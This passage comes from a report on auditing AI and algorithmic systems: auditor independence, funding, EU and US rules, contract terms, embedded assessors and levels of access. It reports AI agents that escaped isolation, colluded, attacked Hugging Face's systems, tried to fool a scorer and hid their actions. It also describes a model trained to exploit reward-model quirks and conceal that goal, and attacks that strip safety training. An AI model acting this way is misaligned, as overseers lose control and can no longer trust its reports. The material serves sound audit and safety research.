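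The experiment also can't separate the effects of assignment, central payment, re-checks and bonuses, because the plants received them together. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but nobody randomised the timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still misreport. If plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win clients, even with re-checks. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, and warn that over a longer period the re-checkers might start to collude with the auditors.

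### How far this carries over to software

An auditor of a loan tool faces the same temptation as an auditor of a dye works. The remedy is harder to apply to algorithmic systems, because a re-check works only if two competent people would make the measurement in the same way. A second auditor of the loan tool could recalculate the bank's approval rates from the decision log, or run the same 200 test applications through the same version of the model, and should get nearly the same numbers as the first. But two teams asked whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon might honestly disagree, and a bonus for matching the re-check would then reward them for guessing each other's answer.

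Software audits are easier to re-check than audits of a plant's emissions. Emissions vary from day to day, but a stored model and log stay the same, so months later a re-checker can still examine exactly what the auditor examined. Re-checks don't need to be frequent to deter cheating. If a regulator re-checks one audit in five at random, an auditor who falsifies ten audits has about an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked.

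Random assignment works best when there are many interchangeable auditors. Forty-two firms took part in the first year in Gujarat, but few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models. A complicated system also takes a long time to learn, and for such cases Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

Gujarat's regulator had also shown that it would act by cutting off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. Honest audits of hiring tools would probably change little if employers faced no penalty.

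Gujarat's regulations also fixed which pollutants to measure, whereas in a software audit the auditee often helps to choose the questions. An honest auditor who asks the wrong questions can still produce a misleading report. The experiment is therefore a better guide to audits of hiring and credit tools, which are numerous and produce countable outcomes, than to audits of the few leading AI models.

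### Who pays

The question of who bears the cost is separate from the question of who picks the auditor, although the same party usually does both.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Auditee | Needs no new institution, and the cost falls on the company that profits from the system | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Pooled fund | The auditor's income doesn't depend on pleasing one company | Someone has to make companies contribute and stop them from controlling the fund |
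| Regulator | The auditor answers to a public body | Budgets are tight, and the regulator may not want to expose its own mistakes |
| Insurer | The insurer loses money if the auditor misses a costly fault | The insurer has little reason to look for harms that nobody claims for |

The Gujarat fund used money raised for the study, so it doesn't show how to finance a permanent fund. A levy is the obvious method. The main US regulator of national banks, for example, charges the banks for its examiners but doesn't let them choose who examines them. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund AI evaluators.

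Fire insurers, who had to pay out when bad wiring burned down a building, backed the creation in the 1890s of Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests electrical products. This model suits harms that lead to insurance claims, but not discrimination by a loan tool that goes undetected and so produces no claims.

If the auditee must pay, it can at least pay a fixed sum in advance. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required payment up front. A client that has already paid can't withhold the fee to punish a bad rating, though it can still take next year's business elsewhere.

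Compulsory rotation of auditors is a popular remedy for that. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for it before the 2002 reform of company auditing, but the reform left it out. Gujarat's experience with rotation is discouraging, because audit firms there had to leave a plant after three years but their next client also wanted a lenient auditor.

### Who has to use an outsider in the EU

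Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of standalone high-risk systems assess their own work, as the vendor of the loan tool would. Notified bodies mainly assess AI in products such as medical devices, where product law already requires outside assessment, and biometric systems whose providers haven't fully applied the official technical standards. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, however, a public supervisor does the assessment and the provider can't choose the assessor.

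Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly audit. The auditor can't have sold the company related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit and must promise not to in the 12 months after it. It can't accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years. Its opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the company must publish the report, although it may remove confidential material.

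The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work. EY, for example, audited Google's and Meta's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. The consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a small specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. The auditors generally passed most of the obligations they examined, but many platforms still received a negative opinion overall, because one failed obligation is enough. Some auditors gave no conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, which were often the most contentious.

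The platforms also tell auditors which benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance. Because the act relies on words such as "reasonable" and "effective", an auditor may confirm that a platform meets a definition the platform wrote.

Article 37's rules on independence resemble Gujarat's old system, except that Gujarat made auditors rotate after three years instead of ten. The EU rules don't include random assignment or routine re-checks, and the nearest thing to a re-check is an investigation by the Commission. This is not evidence that platform auditors falsify anything. The large accounting firms have reputations to protect, and the negative opinions suggest that they are willing to displease a client. But nobody has measured their accuracy as the engineering colleges did for Gujarat's auditors.

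### American mandates and registers

No federal law in the United States requires audits of AI developers. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, proposes audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models, often called frontier models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

States have moved faster. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) covers the new laws in California and Illinois. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds Virginia. The coalition is a campaign group that advised lawmakers on some of these measures, so it is a sympathetic source. The most ambitious bill appears in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026).

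| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, retention and publication |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Creates a state register of AI auditors, and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit |
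| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted 2026 | Has a legislative commission study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law |
| California AB 1 (ASSURE Act) | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers |

Of the four enacted measures, only the Illinois law requires AI developers to have an audit. California's two measures and Virginia's study concern who may call themselves an auditor. A register lets customers check an auditor's standing and lets the state exclude bad auditors, but it doesn't remove the commercial pressure on an auditor whose client chooses and pays them. New York City's hiring-tool law, Local Law 144, has the same weakness.

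The New York State Assembly bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would introduce third-party verification of developers' compliance with safety and transparency rules. Its definition of a verifier excludes a developer's affiliates, but that exclusion alone would allow a separate firm that earns most of its income from the developer.

The ASSURE Act comes closest to the Gujarat reform because the state would assign evaluators to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development for frontier models. The bill would also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues that much of what the public knows about recent incidents comes from companies that chose to report them.

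### What ISO/IEC 42006 certifies

Laws that require a "qualified" auditor need some way to recognise one. In 2025, ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42006, which applies to organisations that issue certificates under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 describes an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to control its AI.

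A certification body examines the vendor's management system against ISO/IEC 42001. An accreditation body examines the certification body against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI, including what the certifier's staff need to know and how much time an audit should take.

A bank can learn from the certificate that the vendor has procedures for, say, finding and correcting bias. But nobody has to measure whether the loan tool treats two groups of applicants alike before the certificate is issued, so the bank could still be buying a poor model from a vendor with excellent procedures.

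Under the general rulebook, a certifier may not certify a management system within two years of advising the client on it. The rulebook also treats income from clients as a potential threat to impartiality that certifiers must manage. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, so accreditation mainly protects against incompetence and the more obvious conflicts of interest.

### Terms to settle before the work starts

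A well-chosen auditor can still fail if the contract lets the auditee decide what the auditor sees and publishes. The two sides should settle these terms before either knows the result and has a reason to bargain over it.

| Term | What to put in writing | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, version, dates, uses and questions, and what the audit leaves out | The title of the report is broader than its questions |
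| Access | The records, systems and staff available, and who selects the samples | The auditee picks the sample |
| Time | Dates for the work, deadlines for handing over records, and a right to extend | Key records arrive on the last day |
| Publication | Who publishes, by what date, and what happens if the auditee cancels | The auditee controls the only copy |
| Redaction | Permitted reasons, how readers learn of a gap, and who settles disputes | Text disappears without a mark |
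| Conflicts of interest | Fees, free services, other work, investments, and any need for future favours | The report doesn't disclose who paid |

For the loan tool, a redaction clause might give the vendor ten working days to remove source code and personal data from the report, but not test results. The auditor would mark each deletion and give the reason, and a named third person would settle any dispute. Without such a clause, the vendor could call an embarrassing error rate "confidential", and the auditor would have no grounds in the contract to object.

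### HireVue's audit in 2021

HireVue, which sells software that assesses job candidates through video interviews, hired Cathy O'Neil's audit firm, ORCAA, to examine its assessments. In January 2021, HireVue announced that the audit had found the assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and disagreed that it supported such a broad claim. The audit had covered only ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. It had not examined the facial analysis or the predictions of employee performance that had drawn most of the criticism. (HireVue had by then dropped facial analysis from new assessments.) Readers had to accept the company's conditions before they could download the report and compare it with the announcement.

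ORCAA may have done the job it agreed to do. Raji and colleagues use the case to show how a company that controls publication can manipulate the work of the consultants it hires. It would have helped if the contract had also let the auditor publish its own summary of the scope and findings, and publicly correct any claim that went beyond them.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on the real systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the datasets and models described earlier. Many of the agents had been given exercises that were impossible to solve as set, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer.

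Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI at the company's invitation. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses more about the terms than is usual, so readers can see how each one shaped the findings.

The inquiry's scope was seven questions on matters such as the models involved, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and their attempts at concealment. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. The inquiry therefore established a good deal about what the agents did but much less about how their training had led to it. One researcher noted that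 OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another, but the team couldn't pursue this.

Excluding the later period also affected the evidence for the included period. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on computers that ran the message store, and the investigators' copy of the messages dated from 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out without the later records.

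OpenAI had planned two days for the visit. It first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, covering the great majority of agents that had used the message board. An auditor limited to two days would have had to generalise from the first sample, which OpenAI had chosen.

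Even in six days, three people couldn't read all of the more than one thousand transcripts. Many were millions of words long, so the team relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and METR couldn't rule out having been misled by them. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation" (Basu, 2026, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*).

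The agreement guaranteed that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the published version to thirty. The investigators replaced some of the other passages with paraphrases, which they marked. They also stated at the front of the report that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can tell where much of the missing material was, but they still have to trust that statement.

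METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also disclosed a non-financial conflict of interest. Its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It acknowledged that this concern had influenced some decisions during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

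The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data. This access would have let the team follow up the question about training.

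### METR's staff inside Anthropic

An embedded assessor works inside an AI company with almost the same access as an employee, instead of visiting for a few days. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

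The arrangement soon produced criticism of the company. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. In a separate review, it found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

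The disagreement had practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Five days after METR's assessment, the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this more on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress than on what it had observed from current models. The timing doesn't show that METR's work prompted the decision. Still, METR had published a finding that was unwelcome to its host, which the ban on vetoes was meant to allow.

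The redactions were less reassuring, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but without it outsiders can't check METR's estimate. Even a clause that allows only "narrow" redactions can let a developer remove a great deal when the most informative evidence is also the most valuable to competitors. One solution would be to let a second qualified body read the full version in confidence and report whether it agrees.

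Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison fits the staff's access better than their appointment, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic invited METR and no law obliges it to continue the arrangement.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI followed in mid-November by making agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

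Using four assessors reduces the company's reliance on one group's judgement. If two of them examine the same claim, each can check the other's work, somewhat as the engineering colleges in Gujarat checked the work of auditors. Without overlapping scopes, the company loses this check, and a problem that falls between two scopes may go unexamined.

A request to delay publication is weaker than a veto, but it can matter a great deal when a company is about to release a model, because a warning published a month after release can't help a customer decide whether to wait. A contract could limit the delay to a fixed number of days and still let the assessor alert a regulator immediately.

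METR now has staff or agreements at both companies, which helps it compare them but also gives it a reason to stay on good terms with both. State assignment of evaluators under the ASSURE Act would reduce that pressure, because a developer that disliked an evaluator's findings couldn't invite a different one instead.

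## Deciding how much access the auditor needs

The METR staff inside Anthropic can see nearly everything an employee sees. Few auditors get that much access, and many don't need it, because the right amount depends on the question. An auditor checking whether a bank approves fewer applicants from group B needs the bank's decision log but may not need the model. If the auditor also has to explain why, they may need the model, its training data and interviews with the loan officers.

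### What each kind of access can establish

| Access to the loan tool | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public traces, such as advertisements, policies and complaints | That the bank uses a score, and that some people think it treated them unfairly | How often this happens |
| Queries | How one version responds to applicants the auditor invents | How it responds to everyone else, and why |
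| Numerical scores, as well as a yes or no | How close each applicant came to the cut-off | What produced the score |
| Parameters and internal values | Which parts of the model drive a result, and which inputs are likely to break it | Where the model learned the pattern, and how the bank uses the output |
| Training data and code | Who is missing from the data, what the labels mean, and which checks the developer wrote | What happened to real applicants |
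| Decision logs | Actual approval rates, overrides and versions | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
| Staff | Why people made particular choices, and which records to ask for | Whether their account is accurate, unless records support it |

Small differences in access can matter. Suppose an auditor tests a bank's scoring tool with two invented applicants who differ only in their group. They score 702 and 668, and the bank's cut-off is 650, so both pass. An auditor who sees only the yes-or-no answers would miss the difference in scores, even though a second bank with a cut-off of 690 would accept one applicant and reject the other.

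*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Queries produce evidence about the specific system under audit, work on any type of model, and let the auditor test situations that haven't come up yet. But this evidence is only reliable if the auditor is querying the version that customers use and the developer isn't tampering with the answers.

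### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that queries are useful but not enough for a rigorous audit. Testing can reveal faults, but even a thousand passed tests don't prove that a system has none. Some of the worst failures come from inputs that no person would think of typing.

With white-box access, the auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, then keep making the changes that bring the system closer to a failure. For language models, this sometimes produces strings of apparent gibberish that make a model ignore its safety training. Researchers first developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models using open ones, where they could do this calculation.

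An auditor who can retrain a model can also look for abilities that its developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples undid most of a model's safety training. This matters if customers can retrain the model or someone might steal it.

Queries also test the model together with the rest of the system. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

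Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefits of access to a model's internal values with a hypothetical test of whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and check them for pandering. Access to internal values also lets the auditor check whether the model registers a user's claim to be conservative or liberal. If the values contain no trace of that claim, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to it. Casper and colleagues admit that methods for reading internal values are imperfect. Their paper reviews what each kind of access makes possible but doesn't measure how much each improves an audit.

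### Access, queries and computing power measured together

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much access an auditor needs. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor, and varied three resources: access, data and compute. At the lowest level of access, the probes received only the model's answer. Higher levels added its numerical scores and then its internal layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data was the number of queries, and compute was the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times with different random starting points.

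| | Fairness gap | Altered answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | By how much do the model's average outputs differ between two groups? | Does the reported answer really belong to this input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) |
| Number of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | 1–1,400 for each model | 100–3,000 for each model |
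| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Most useful resource | Queries and probe size | Access | Access to one internal layer |

For the fairness gap, extra queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see enough outputs already has the necessary information.

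In the task on altered answers, a dishonest developer receives a query about one person and returns the model's answer for a similar person who got the opposite result. A company could do this to make a biased model look fair. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by how often it rates a randomly chosen altered answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

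Probes that saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries they had. Access to the numerical score raised the average by 0.08, the layer nearest the output by 0.06 and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains more information about the person the model was actually scoring. Even with full access to the layers, the average was only about 0.7, so the typical probe was still far from reliable. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

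For the lie detector, the researchers used recorded replies to true-or-false questions, some from models instructed to deceive. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the detector's score by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit by revealing only that layer.

Goyal and colleagues drew curves joining the combinations of resources that gave equally good audits. The curves show that one resource can partly replace another. Without internal layers, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the lie detector's score by about 0.17. With them, the same increase added only about 0.06. But on average, 3,000 transcripts without internal layers scored slightly lower (0.90) than 100 transcripts with one layer (0.92), and having both was best (0.98).

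The amount of extra data needed to make up for less access also varied between models. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. On Mistral, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A law that set the required access based on tests of one model might therefore require too little or too much for another. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and compute together, which would also give the two sides more to negotiate over. A company that refuses to reveal internal values could offer many more queries, though these would be a poor substitute when checking for altered answers.

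Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. This is the most worrying result, because an auditor seldom knows in advance which kind of lie to expect. Probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing in one set of tests, where models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions. Extra transcripts often made results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes fit the original kind too closely.

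The study has several other limits. The auditors were simulated and learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors usually lack. In the first two tasks, the models were tiny classifiers that the researchers built themselves, with five inputs and invented data. The contour curves use the best of the 64 runs, so they somewhat overstate typical results, though a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The study also left out training data, decision logs and interviews, which in an audit of a bank may matter more than access to any of the model's internal layers.

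Its results conflict with Casper and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest. Queries were enough to compare average outcomes but useless against a developer who altered yes-or-no answers. Casper and colleagues worry most about rare, severe failures, which none of the three tasks involved searching for.

### Four teams search for a hidden objective

In a 2025 experiment, human auditors did carry out such a search. Companies often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores answers as a human judge might. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted reward models would score highly, even if users wouldn't want them.

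The researchers first trained the model on invented articles about 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these quirks. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggested that it had learned the general objective. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams who knew none of this then had about three days to investigate the model.

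| Team | Access | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Parameters and training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Parameters and training data, but used the model only through queries | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Never (more than 14) | More than 70 |

Team 3's result is the most informative because the team succeeded without looking inside the model, so in this case the training data mattered more than the parameters. The team wrote the opening words of a supposed private note and had the model continue it. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when a search for a recurring fictional name, Carlos Mendoza, turned up one of the invented articles. Only about one document in 10,000 was an invented article, so reading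 documents at random would have been impractical.

Teams 1 and 2 used a tool that breaks a model's internal values into recognisable concepts. Marks and colleagues later found that Team 1 could have reached the same documents by searching the training data for text with a similar meaning.

Team 4 could have succeeded in principle, because the model could describe all 52 quirks when asked directly about the Oxford study. But the team didn't know the study existed, and there were too many possible explanations to search through by conversation alone. This is good evidence that auditors with only query access struggle to know what to ask.

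The auditing game is weaker support for any general ranking of the kinds of access. Only four teams took part, and they differed in size and background. Team 4's members came from outside Anthropic and may have been less familiar with its models. Most importantly, the training data described the hidden objective in plain words, whereas a real fault might come from thousands of slightly skewed examples, none of them suspicious on its own. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a copy of the model and its data so that others can test their methods. Anthropic has since published *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that covers 14 kinds of hidden behaviour.

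### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Outsiders have rarely obtained the model, code and training data of a working decision system. Journalists obtained all three in Rotterdam, where the city used a model to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations from 2017 to 2021. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model. Each year, officials ranked the city's roughly 30,000 recipients by risk score and investigated about 1,000 of those at the top. Some investigators visited recipients' homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

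*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how the news organisation Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting the material. It sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe, and only Rotterdam handed over a model. The city sent the source code first and the model file about a year later. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. When the journalists looked at the code behind the charts, they found that the city had accidentally included the training data, without names or addresses.

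They made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and compared the scores. They did the same for other characteristics. When they changed everyone's Dutch to poor, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when they changed it to good. It flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men.

For these comparisons, the journalists only needed to enter people's details into the model and read the scores. An auditor with black-box access could have done the same, given a list of the model's 315 inputs and realistic profiles to enter. The journalists also learned things from the code, data and internal documents that they could not have learned by querying the model.

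- The code included a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that nobody had used it.
- Age had by far the most influence on the score, but the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative file of that size would have had about 880.
- About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of recipients whom the city had investigated at random.
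- Many people were in the data because of anonymous tips, or because the city had investigated a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood.

Queries could have shown that the model gave young people harsh scores, but the training data showed that those scores were based on 52 cases, which gave the city a reason to distrust them.

Even with this access, the journalists couldn't compare error rates between groups, because the city withheld the labels that recorded who had committed fraud. They could show that the model flagged women more often than men, but not whether it was wrong about women more often. The data also came from past investigations and so didn't represent all recipients, although tests on synthetic data mostly gave similar results.

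The audit also came late, since Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021 after its own tests showed bias in it. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) notes that six years passed between the model's introduction and a full public account of it. Freedom-of-information laws generally cover public bodies, so the same approach wouldn't have worked on a private bank.

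### Auditing without the auditee's consent

When a company refuses access, outsiders can still gather evidence. They can create test accounts for invented users and compare what the system shows each one. They can scrape, which means using software to copy large numbers of web pages. Or they can ask real users to donate data, often through a browser extension that records what appears on the screen.

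Each method has gaps. A new test account lacks the years of history that affect a real person's results. Scraping shows what a platform published, but rarely who saw it. Donated data comes from real accounts, but people who volunteer for research may differ from those who don't. A researcher can fill some of these gaps by combining methods, for example by checking whether test accounts see the same job advertisements as donors of the same age.

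The legal risks are considerable. Many websites prohibit false accounts and automated copying, and American researchers long feared prosecution under the country's main anti-hacking law. Christian Sandvig, who had proposed audits of internet platforms in 2014, and other researchers challenged that law in court. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the law does not make breaking a website's terms of service a crime in itself. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close a researcher's account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers, saying they had violated its users' privacy.

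Scraping and data donation can collect information about people who never agreed to take part, such as a donor's friends. European privacy law may then require the researchers to justify keeping it.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. The companies would also protect those researchers from losing their accounts. Independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies, because a company embarrassed by a finding is poorly placed to judge whether the researcher acted in good faith. A safe harbour would make it safer for researchers to use the access they already have, but it wouldn't give them decision logs or training files.

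Some of the official routes have closed. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou was the lead author of a British taskforce's report on the problem. After gathering evidence for a year, the taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

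### The EU's right of access for researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Before the act, researchers depended on whatever the companies chose to offer (Irish media regulator, *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), so researchers should be able to request data on it too.

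Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. One, Article 40(12), lets them use publicly accessible data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children's health. This route is also open to researchers at nonprofit organisations, according to *Researchers’ access to data*, a guide from the Romanian regulator ANCOM. The Commission reported in *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) that it has opened several cases to enforce Article 40(12) and has fined X.

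Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see, which could include reports from users or a platform's internal rules for removing posts. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests and study a systemic risk in the EU. They must show why they need the data and how they will protect it. A national regulator checks all this before the platform must provide the data. Many of the largest platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator makes most of the final decisions.

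When the official portal opened in late October 2025, Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on the first day, with a colleague, for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the rejection that followed in February. The regulator found that the applicants had failed five of the seven conditions. They hadn't sufficiently justified the data and the period they asked for, or shown that they could keep the data secure. They also hadn't proved that they were eligible researchers, although they worked full-time at universities, because their documents were in the wrong language.

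Goanta and Iamnitchi had applied through the Dutch regulator, expecting Dutch law to govern the process. But the Dutch regulator only gave an opinion, and the Irish regulator made the binding decision under Irish law. The Irish regulator accepts documents only in English or Irish, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, since they applied before most of the official guidance existed. They advise other applicants to treat the application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

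Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 but had still not approved one by mid-September, more than ten months after the portal opened. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) attributes this account to a conference talk in Hamburg by Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German institute GESIS. Weller also found the platforms' catalogues of available data superficial, which makes it hard to request the right data. The right of access had produced no private data by then, so it was of little practical use to an auditor, although some delay is reasonable for a new procedure that covers very sensitive data.

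Article 40 will be narrow even if it starts to work well. It doesn't cover the loan tool, because the tool's vendor is not a large platform. The Rotterdam journalists couldn't have used the route for private data either, because they didn't work for a research organisation. Hartmann and colleagues wanted lawmakers to extend access to journalists and campaign groups, and to add a similar right to the AI Act, at least for high-risk systems.

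### Protecting secrets while giving access

Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or personal data. This is a strong argument against emailing an auditor a copy of a leading AI model, which might be worth billions of dollars, but a weaker one against letting the auditor examine the model without taking anything away.

Ordinary queries are not completely safe either. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used such queries to work out details of a model, extract training data or train a cheaper imitation. AI companies accept these risks from millions of paying customers, so they seem to have little reason to refuse an auditor the same access.

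Casper and colleagues suggest several safeguards. A company could keep the model on its own servers and run the auditor's tests on it, including tests that use internal values. The auditor could prepare by practising on a mock version of the model and data. Deciding which results are safe to release is difficult, because a few of the model's parameters might reveal very little, while a seemingly harmless set of calculations could let someone reconstruct many more. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

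Another option is a secure room at the company, where auditors can use the full model but can't copy it. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites, which also hold secrets. The auditors would sign confidentiality agreements, as employees do. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

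The main drawback of both arrangements is that the company runs the computers. It could watch which tests the auditor runs, or supply a slightly different model. The auditor can reduce this risk by checking the model's hash against one recorded earlier and by repeating some queries through an ordinary customer account. A company can also restrict access in a secure setting. OpenAI let outside investigators work in its offices after the Hugging Face breach, but Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved.

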